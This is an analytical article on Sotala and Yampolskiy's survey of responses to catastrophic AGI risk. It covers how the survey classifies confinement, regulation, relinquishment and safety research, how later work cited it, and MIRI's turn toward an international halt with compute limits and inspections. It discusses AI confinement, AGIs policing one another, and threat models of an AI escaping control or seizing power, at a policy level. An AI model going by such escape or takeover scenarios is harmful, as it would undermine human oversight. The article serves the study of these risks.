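Competition would make it difficult to keep an AGI confined, because a company or army that did so would be slower than a rival that didn't. By 2013, trading programs were already making decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for people to approve each one. The US military wanted the operators of armed robots eventually to supervise and step in if something went wrong, rather than authorise each attack.

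Universal confinement would therefore probably require regulation, and would face the same arms race. The best defence of the order in the conclusion is that one team can confine its own AGI without anyone else's agreement. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" also suggests developing cheap, easy-to-use confinement software for teams that create AGI unexpectedly, but cautions that these teams might then feel they had done enough.

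### Research needs people to use it

Calling research the primary solution raises a similar problem. The survey's test covers other developers' AGIs too, so somebody has to find a safe design and other developers have to adopt it. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finishing a safe design in time, and there is a 20% chance that nearly all developers then use it. The chance of passing the test is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

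| | 20% chance of adoption | 60% chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% chance of a safe design | 6% | 18% |
| 60% chance of a safe design | 12% | 36% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why the two kinds of effort are hard to rank. In this example, regulation that tripled the chance of adoption would do more good than funding that doubled the chance of a safe design, although regulation would achieve nothing if no safe design existed. Which deserves more money depends on how much each improvement costs.

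If the first powerful AGI is safe and can stop all the others, it hardly matters whether other developers adopt safe designs. The case for putting research first is therefore strongest for people who expect one AGI to take control quickly. In a soft takeoff with many competing developers, research and regulation depend on each other much more. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the best course may combine several proposals, but they judge each class of proposals mostly on its own.

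### Where the classes overlap

Several proposals would fit just as well under another heading.

| Proposal | Where the survey puts it | Where else it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec's law requiring AGIs to be safe and subservient | Integration | Regulation |
| A complete ban on a project by a review board | Regulation | Relinquishment, if the board bans every AGI project |
| Wilson's temporary prohibition | Regulation | Relinquishment |
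| A ban until people can settle conflicts between human and robot values | Relinquishment | Regulation |
| Kurzweil's bans on particular dangerous features | Relinquishment | Regulation |
| Public funding for safe AGI | Regulation | A class of its own |
| Laws in a formal language that programmers build into robots | AGI design | Regulation or integration |

"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" acknowledges some overlap between its categories. It treats the "AGI Nanny" as both a form of mass surveillance and an AGI design. It also says that plans for AGIs to police one another resemble integration but are really variants of proposals for safe design.

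Most overlaps do little harm in a literature review, since a reader can find the proposal under either heading. They matter more when the survey judges a whole class of proposals. McGinnis's plan for public funding and Goertzel and Pitt's plan for open-source development both appear under "regulate research", although all three writers proposed them as alternatives to regulation. The survey's two reasons for supporting regulation, past successes and the danger of an arms race, don't explain why anyone should fund safety research.

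As a result, the part on society gives no separate verdict on the option that the authors finally call the primary solution. Its proposals for encouraging safety research take up three short paragraphs. The case for funding comes mostly from elsewhere in the survey, for example from the argument that integration cannot work without safe AGIs.

The classification might have been clearer if it had sorted proposals by what developers would have to do: stop work, ask permission, meet a design standard, or accept money for safety research. This would have put all the bans together and separated McGinnis's grants from Posner's federal board. But it would also have split up detailed plans such as Wilson's treaty, which combines several of these measures, making it harder to describe what each writer proposed.

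### Did the survey reject a pause?

The survey's categories of regulation and relinquishment overlap, which affects how to read its best-known verdict. Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation, which includes Wilson's temporary prohibition, but reject relinquishment, which includes a ban considered by Weng, Chen and Sun that might have lasted only "until appropriate solutions are developed".

Wilson proposes a prohibition as only one part of a larger treaty, while Weng and his co-authors treat the ban itself as the remedy. But once a prohibition begins, both plans face much the same practical problems. Governments have to stop the same research, detect the same secret projects and decide when it is safe to continue.

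The lack of a precedent for giving up a general technology "for good" is weak evidence against a temporary ban of either kind. The survey's other main objection is that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, but worse. This objection also applies to Wilson's prohibition, because stopping research is harder than supervising it.

The authors rejected permanent relinquishment but gave no separate verdict on a pause, so it would be misleading to say that they considered and rejected one, or that they endorsed one. They supported regulation in general without saying which kind would work best, and their doubts about verification and arms races apply to any international halt.

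### How reliable is the method?

Sotala and Yampolskiy mainly wanted to map the field for newcomers and experienced researchers, and their comments on the proposals were secondary. The survey works better as a map than as a ranking. It covers an unusually wide range of proposals, including many that the authors reject. It includes the views of critics of AGI research, people who wanted to build AGI quickly, and people who thought the danger was imaginary.

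"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" describes no search procedure, so nobody can repeat the search or tell what it was likely to miss. Medical reviews often report their databases, search terms and reasons for excluding studies. Academic databases would have missed the blog posts, but the survey could still have listed the places searched.

The lack of a common standard for judging proposals is a more serious weakness. The authors give no scores and don't say how much weight they put on feasibility, cost or effectiveness. Their treatment of formal verification illustrates the problem. Attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs relied on assumptions that didn't hold in practice. Proving that an AGI will keep respecting human values looks much harder, and the authors say it may be impossible. They still recommend trying, since they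 know of no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe. They don't ask whether relinquishment might also be worth trying despite poor odds.

A failed ban might do more harm than a failed proof, but the relinquishment verdict doesn't mention the harm failure could cause. That verdict is one paragraph of three sentences. The verdict in favour of regulation is equally short, so length alone doesn't show bias. But a paragraph that short is a weaker basis for dismissing a whole class of proposals than for cautiously supporting one.

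The authors' ties to MIRI are another reason for caution. The journal version lists MIRI as Sotala's affiliation, although he was already a former researcher there in 2013. In it, the authors also thank Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process". MIRI researched safe AGI, so it would benefit if people accepted such research as the primary solution. The verdict need not reflect self-interest, since people who already believe in safety research are more likely to work at such an institute. But the survey's agreement with MIRI is not independent evidence that the verdict is right.

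Outside comments provided some protection against the authors' bias. The authors opened the draft to comments from anyone for a week, although the few replies visible under *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* don't discuss the proposals. The journal version thanks several LessWrong users, two anonymous reviewers and 47 other people by name for their comments. Many of the 47, including Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard, Miller and Shulman, had written proposals that the survey describes, so they were well placed to notice if the authors had misunderstood those proposals.

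The list of named commenters has gaps on the most disputed verdicts. It does not include Joy, McKibben and Weng, who had proposed or considered giving up AGI; Posner, McGinnis and Wilson, who wrote about government policy; or the sceptics Nordmann and Dennett. The authors may have asked some of them and received no answer. Berglas and Branwen are on the list, but neither was arguing for limits on hardware by then, so it includes few obvious defenders of relinquishment.

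The comments and the review left the five verdicts essentially unchanged between the 2013 report and the journal version. The authors' warning that they "do not have final answers" applies to all five verdicts, but a newcomer could easily miss it. MIRI recommended the survey as an introduction for people who knew nothing about the subject, and those readers would have had little reason to suspect that "not viable" was a preliminary judgement.

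## How later work cited the survey

Researchers have cited the survey for more than a decade, but it is hard to say how often, partly because it exists in several versions.

### Counting the citations

In February 2025, PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed 12 citations of the journal version. The actual number is almost certainly higher, because much work on AGI risk appears in computer science and policy publications that a philosophy archive does not cover closely.

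In September 2025, Rankless' *Kaj Sotala*, a profile page that uses the citation database OpenAlex, listed 154 citations for nine of Sotala's papers combined. An even split would give each paper about 17, but citations are rarely spread evenly, and literature reviews often attract more than their share. Rankless also counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, which excludes many recent or obscure papers. These figures suggest that the survey has at least a dozen citations and possibly many more, but they don't give a reliable total.

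Some citations are also attached to the wrong record. The one-page correction that Sotala and Yampolskiy published in May 2015 has its own entry in the publisher's system. By September 2021 that entry listed at least two citing works, a chapter by João Guerreiro and an article by Alexey Turchin and colleagues. These writers presumably meant to cite the survey, since the correction contains only references. Anyone who looked up only the main article could miss these citations.

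A copy of the journal version downloaded in November 2019 lists three more recent citing works. One is Yampolskiy's paper on why programmers don't evolve software, and another, on containing AGI, is by James Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy. So one of the survey's authors wrote or co-wrote at least two of these five citing works. Self-citations are weak evidence of a paper's influence on others, though researchers often have good reasons for them.

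### Reprints and a revised chapter

In December 2015 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, reposted Sotala and Yampolskiy's text on its website under Yampolskiy's name alone. A 2017 Springer book reused it in two chapters, one on the risks and one on the responses. The book gave the survey new readers, but its inclusion was not an independent endorsement, because Yampolskiy was one of the book's four editors, as were Miller and Armstrong, whose work the survey discusses.

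The chapter on responses updates the journal version with new references. It adds Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several essays from 2014 and 2015 by Paul Christiano on "approval-directed" agents, which would choose the actions their overseer would approve of most. It also adds a 2015 open letter on research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and a blog post by Scott Alexander about AI researchers who took the danger seriously.

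These additions mostly concern AGI design and the subject's growing respectability. In the chapter's summary, the societal proposals still range from ignoring the issue to banning AGI entirely, and regulation is still listed among the promising ones.

The chapter's summary oddly calls regulation, merging with machines and confinement promising in the short term, whereas the introduction to the journal version called them promising in the medium term. The change makes sense for regulation, which governments could begin at once, but much less for merging with machines, since nobody in 2017 was close to uploading a person. The authors may have meant "before value learning is ready", but a reader who saw only the summary could conclude that they expected brain technology to help soon.

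### A map for other researchers

MIRI had also recommended the 2013 report as a guide for researchers, and some used it that way. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter called the survey an extensive earlier review of the field, but said the field had grown significantly since and offered their own paper as a source of more recent references. Citing the survey this way does not require agreeing with any of its verdicts. Everitt and colleagues cite a different paper by Sotala, from 2017, when they respond to the argument that speed alone cannot make a machine smarter than people because a dog that thought faster would still never beat a decent human at chess. They reply that an AGI might also have better ways of representing problems.

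The growth they describe was uneven. They compare research agendas from several groups, including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, and find that many of the same problems recur:

- giving an AGI the right goals, and making sure it keeps them;
- making it cooperate when people try to correct mistakes in its design;
- protecting it from attackers;
- preventing fatal mistakes while it is still learning;
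- understanding its decisions.

Everitt and colleagues found that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. In their own review, policy comes last, after sections on what AGI is, when it might arrive, what could go wrong and how to design it safely. Sotala and Yampolskiy had put proposals for society first among their three classes. By 2018 the technical classes had large research programmes, and researchers could replace much of the survey's technical half with newer work, but there were fewer obvious successors within the field to its section on what society might do.

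Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk, used the survey's structure more directly. In 2015 he posted on LessWrong a chart of proposed safety solutions that he had begun as an illustration of the survey. He kept its three classes of proposals and added categories such as using AI to help build a safe AI. He also separated simple solutions from complex ones. People already know how to carry out simple solutions, such as not creating AI at all, but he thought most were weak. Complex solutions could be much stronger but would need long research, which might not finish in time.

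This distinction handles a ban better than the survey's verdict does. Calling relinquishment "not viable" rules it out, whereas Turchin's chart keeps it as an option with a particular strength and weakness. However, calling a ban "simple" understates the difficulty of getting every country to obey it.

### Local and global solutions

Turchin returned to the subject with David Denkenberger and Brian Green in the 2019 article listed under the correction. They divided safety proposals into local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. A global solution is close to what the survey's test requires. Turchin and his co-authors thought most proposals were local solutions that did not address what other developers might build.

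The difference between the two becomes large when many groups can build AGI. Suppose a local method gives each project a 99% chance of being safe, independently of the others. With one project, the chance of a failure is 1%. With 100 projects, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

One failure matters if the safe AGIs cannot contain the unsafe one. A global solution must therefore reduce the number of AGI projects, make failures much rarer, or provide something that can deal with them.

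Turchin and his co-authors sort the global solutions into four groups, which correspond roughly to parts of the survey.

| Global solution | How it would prevent danger everywhere | Closest match in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | People ban AGI or otherwise prevent its use | Relinquishment |
| One AI | The first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating another | A single safe AGI, or an AGI Nanny |
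| A network of AIs | Many AIs keep one another in check and stop any that turn dangerous | AGIs that police one another |
| Humans inside AI | People enhance themselves or become part of the AI | Enhancement, especially uploading |

The scheme leaves out doing nothing, because that wouldn't stop anybody. It has no separate group for regulation either, because regulation is a way of reaching one of the four outcomes. A regulator might, for example, reduce the number of AI projects or enforce a ban. This avoids some of the survey's overlap between regulation and relinquishment. But the scheme is less useful to a government deciding what to do next year, because it describes where the world should end up more than how to get there.

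### From a list of options to a risk model

In a 2016 article on how superintelligence might lead to catastrophe, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, the co-founders of GCRI, suggested a way to provide the common standard that the survey lacks. They built a model from the published literature using *fault trees*, a method engineers apply to accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the events that would have to happen first, showing which are dangerous alone and which only in combination. The model also shows where people could intervene.

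A small tree illustrates the method. Suppose a catastrophe requires that somebody builds an unsafe AGI (a 40% chance) and that its confinement then fails (a 50% chance). The risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

| Measure | Unsafe AGI built | Confinement fails | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Review boards | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Better confinement | 40% | 40% | 16% |
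| Both | 30% | 40% | 12% |

These figures are invented, but someone who disagreed with them could say which number was wrong, which is difficult with a verdict such as "not viable". The table also shows that a measure can be worth taking even if it would fail on its own, because it leaves less risk for other measures to reduce.

Barrett and Baum offered their model as a foundation for quantitative work, but the method cannot supply the probabilities such work needs. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate by testing many valves, but nobody can test many AGIs. A fault tree can also omit a route to disaster that nobody has thought of, and the total probability would then look more precise than it was.

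### An encyclopedia's version of the verdicts

The clearest reuse of the survey's verdicts on what society should do is in Wikipedia's article on the regulation of AI, which editors were still updating in 2026. Its passage on AGI relies heavily on the survey, and the article cites the survey together with Barrett and Baum for its main comparison of society's options.

| Option | The encyclopedia's version | What it leaves out |
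| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Impractical | The argument that nobody can be confident enough to justify it |
| Ban AGI | Impractical | That the precedents concern giving up a technology "for good" |
| Regulate | A positive way to manage AI | Doubts about which regulation would work, and whether any is feasible |
| Enhance humans | Potentially complementary, for example through brain–computer interfaces | The preference for uploading, and the expectation that AGIs would eventually outperform uploads |
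| Integrate AGIs | A question of the legal standing and moral rights of conscious, ethically aware AGIs | Whether law and trade could protect people from AGIs |

The encyclopedia preserves the survey's broad pattern, in which regulation does well, enhancement might help, and doing nothing and banning AGI do badly. But "impractical" is the wrong word for doing nothing, which is the easiest option. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected doing nothing because they thought it reckless and a ban because they thought it would not work, whereas the encyclopedia gives the impression that both options failed for the same reason.

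The encyclopedia's entry on integration differs most from its source. It covers only conscious, ethically aware AGIs, although Hanson's argument for property law does not require AGIs to be conscious or ethical. This excludes the machines that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy most, whose values might be hostile or simply strange.

The article also mentions AI safety research, but only alongside review boards, as part of regulating research. It omits that Sotala and Yampolskiy ultimately ranked funding for such research above regulation. It lists international mass surveillance as a possible means of arms control but omits their ethical objection to it. The passage ends with the concern that regulation might prevent the development of AGI, which Joy and McKibben would have considered a success.

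The article also says that options are "seen as" impractical without saying who sees them that way. Its two sources date from 2014 and 2016. Because the article earlier mentions that Elon Musk and others called in 2023 for a moratorium on training more powerful AI systems, readers could easily take the later sentence as a settled judgement on that proposal. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote years before anyone made it, and gave no separate verdict on a temporary halt.

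The encyclopedia also cites the survey as its source for the AGI Nanny. It describes the idea fairly but doesn't mention Goertzel, who proposed it. Such omissions are common when authors cite a review instead of the original work. This one matters because Sotala and Yampolskiy collected many proposals they did not support, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the Nanny was their idea.

### The debate about a pause

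The survey seems to have played little visible part in the public argument over pausing AI. In the open letter that Musk signed in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's notes list about a dozen works on the dangers of AI, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but not the survey. The institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence is only a few lines long and cites nothing. The investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against restricting AI in a long essay of June 2023, did not cite the survey either.

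Three texts are a small sample, and open letters and essays rarely review the literature. The March 2023 letter is the most informative of the three because it did cite research on the risk. It probably cited Bostrom's book rather than the survey because the book was far better known and made the case for danger at greater length.

Both sides of the debate over a pause would have found the survey awkward to cite. Supporters could have cited its case for international regulation, but they would have had to explain why the difficulties it lists would not also defeat a pause. Opponents could have quoted "not viable", but that phrase referred to giving up AGI altogether, and the letter called for a six-month pause.

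## What the authors and their institute later said about halting AI

Yampolskiy co-wrote the verdict that relinquishment was "not viable", and MIRI published it. Both later came to support a halt to the most advanced AI development. Sotala has written little about whether to slow or halt AI.

### Yampolskiy and Sotala

Yampolskiy became much more pessimistic about making AGI safe after the survey, in which he and Sotala had put research into safe AGI first. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) cited evidence from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and he made a similar case in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. According to SciTechDaily, he reviewed the literature, found no evidence that people could control AI safely, and concluded that nobody should develop it without proof that such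 control is possible.

Press accounts differ on what Yampolskiy wanted. UofL News, published by his university, reported that he wanted developers to slow or suspend their work until they could assure its safety. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* presents his book as a call to stop developing AI, on the grounds that nobody can control it safely.

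If control is only unproven, a proof would end the suspension. But if full control is impossible and developers must have it before they continue, the suspension would be permanent, which is the relinquishment "for good" that the survey rejected. Yampolskiy could avoid this by accepting less than full control, as people do when they fly in aircraft that might crash. However, an air crash doesn't threaten everyone, so he has some reason to demand more from AI.

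His later work also doesn't answer the survey's main objection to a ban, which is the difficulty of enforcing it. If AI is uncontrollable, people have a stronger reason to want a ban, but it is no easier for governments to enforce.

Sotala's more recent writing on AI has been about what the systems can do. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post, he described simple tasks that the leading language models of the time failed. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest, but an online solver found one with 15 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an illegal move. When Sotala instead began by asking Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

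Sotala concluded that the models could not reliably apply what they had learned to new situations, and that AGI would need further breakthroughs. He added that he would not change his mind if later models passed the same tests, since developers could easily train them on those tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so his examples are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. His view made a halt seem less urgent, but he did not use it to argue against one.

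### MIRI's change of strategy

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. When it issued the survey in 2013, it was concentrating on the theory of how an idealised agent should reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering, but in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

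In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI changed its strategy the same year. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in an early 2024 update that MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not go that far, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. In December 2024 MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI 2024).

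The proposed halt is still meant to be temporary. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to improve human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading, and then leave the problem of safe AI to those smarter people. Regulators would probably find it easier to judge whether enhancement had worked than whether a superintelligence was safe. But uploading may take decades, and the halt would have to last that long.

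Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She supported some work on regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies and building scientific agreement than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

### Why MIRI changed its mind

Until 2023 MIRI broadly shared the survey's doubts. Bourgon wrote that an international halt was so obviously difficult to enforce that the institute had put much more hope in a technical solution. Four developments help explain why MIRI changed its view, but only two of them weaken the survey's argument that a halt would fail.

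| Development | Effect on the case for a halt |
| --- | --- |
| Less hope for safety research | Makes the main alternative look worse |
| Shorter forecasts | Leave less time for research, but also for diplomacy |
| Concentrated computing hardware | Makes violations easier to detect |
| Wider concern about extinction | Makes political support more likely |

MIRI's lower hopes for safety research matter most in Bourgon's account. If research had a 30% chance of preventing catastrophe and a campaign for a halt had a 5% chance, research would be the better choice. If research's chance fell to 2%, the campaign would be the better choice, even though a halt was no more feasible than before. Bourgon similarly thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

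GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and suggested that developers might reach dangerous AGI with few new ideas. In late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll on how many years away AGI was. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Research that needs 30 years is of little use if AGI is nine years away, but an early date also makes it harder to negotiate a treaty in time.

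One of the survey's premises was that mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously, but a decade later hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority. Bourgon was also encouraged by a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was. This concern is still far from consent to a binding limit, though MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute had become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

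Katja Grace described a notable lack of interest in slowing AI among the safety researchers she knew in 2022, which suggests that the community around MIRI was itself slow to consider a halt. Some of the change in 2023 may therefore have come from people examining an option they had dismissed.

Bourgon's update does not list the concentration of hardware among its reasons. That concentration became important when MIRI had to explain how governments would enforce a halt.

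### The draft agreement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. The book's online supplement includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which MIRI reports that members of Congress had asked what legislation would help. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all of whom worked at MIRI, published a full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

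The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. An executive council, at first just these two, would decide unanimously. A technical body would inspect facilities and update the rules. The central limits concern the number of computing operations in a training run:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
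| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4, and California's frontier AI law applies only above 10²⁶. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow special training runs, such as those for medicine.

To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at the upper limit would take them

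10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. But a hundred hidden clusters working together without any loss of speed could finish in two weeks. This is one reason the agreement would also restrict research on training a model across many sites.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run, and the technical body could pause it. Members could demand inspections at short notice and respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice.

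Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had been solving safety problems for years and largely agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also require progress on other problems, such as unemployment and concentrated power.

MIRI has given different advice about how to halt AI. In a note to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it advises against first steps that would only preserve the option of a later shutdown, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand. But the November report and the 2026 summary both describe a gradual route that begins with tracking chips domestically and exchanging limited information. The gradual route is more realistic, though it takes time that MIRI thinks people may not have.

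### How well it answers the survey

Like the European and Californian laws, the agreement relies on a count of computing operations, which avoids much of the problem of defining AGI. Its rules on research still face that problem because they cover training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Experts could easily disagree about which methods would do this, much as Goertzel and Pitt had predicted.

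The research rules are also hard to do without, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that developers need, by about a factor of three a year at the rate Scher and colleagues use. If the factor is *r*, a single chip can match what 16 do today after

ln 16 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until one chip can match 16 |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 6.8 |
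| 1.1 times | 29 |

An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so inspectors would soon have to worry about those too. To make a halt last several decades, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress to roughly 10% per year. One secret breakthrough could still undo most of that delay. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, which equals 21 years of progress at the slowest rate in the table.

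They hope to detect forbidden research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence services. This might be practical because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few researchers can discuss an idea without leaving any physical trace. A long halt requires limits on both large training runs and research into algorithms, and the agreement is therefore much more convincing on the first than on the second.

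Scher and colleagues take the survey's worry about rivals seriously. They think an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between just the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. They would therefore offer other countries security and access to permitted AI to join, and pressure those that refused.

A violation by one of the two leaders, China or the United States, would be the hardest to deal with. Because the council decides unanimously, the accused country could block a finding against itself. The other could then impose sanctions, prepare to leave or use force, and a strike on a facility in either country could start the kind of war that Miller feared.

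The agreement does avoid two of the survey's objections to relinquishment. It is designed to be temporary, and it would leave people with substitutes, since they could keep existing systems and develop narrow AI.

### The case against a halt

Opponents doubt that such an agreement would hold, and the National Institute for Public Policy has warned that China would cheat. The draft partly addresses this warning by having each country send inspectors and use its own intelligence services, so that neither would have to take the other's word.

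Inspectors can report an open violation but cannot prevent it. If a government expelled them from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days at the speed assumed above. The requirement to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal would do little to stop a government willing to do this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips because people would lose less and governments would be more likely to agree.

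Some critics think a halt would be harmful even if it worked. In a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, discussed the danger that institutions strong enough to enforce an indefinite pause might become a permanent global tyranny. The draft would give governments central control of computing and a list of researchers to watch, so this danger is real. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their reply assumes that those people could control it, which MIRI thinks unlikely. The reply should therefore appeal most to readers more optimistic than MIRI about safety, though many of them will also see less need for a halt.

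A failed halt can also do harm, for example if governments exempt military projects and only the most cautious developers stop. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. These are good reasons to delay binding limits until most leading countries can agree to them, but not to delay registering chips or developing better inspection methods.

In July 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues republished their proposal in conference proceedings and still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist. That September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing superintelligence. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American one that would also temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to LessWrong's page *AI Development Pause*. By early October no government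 had enacted a ban.
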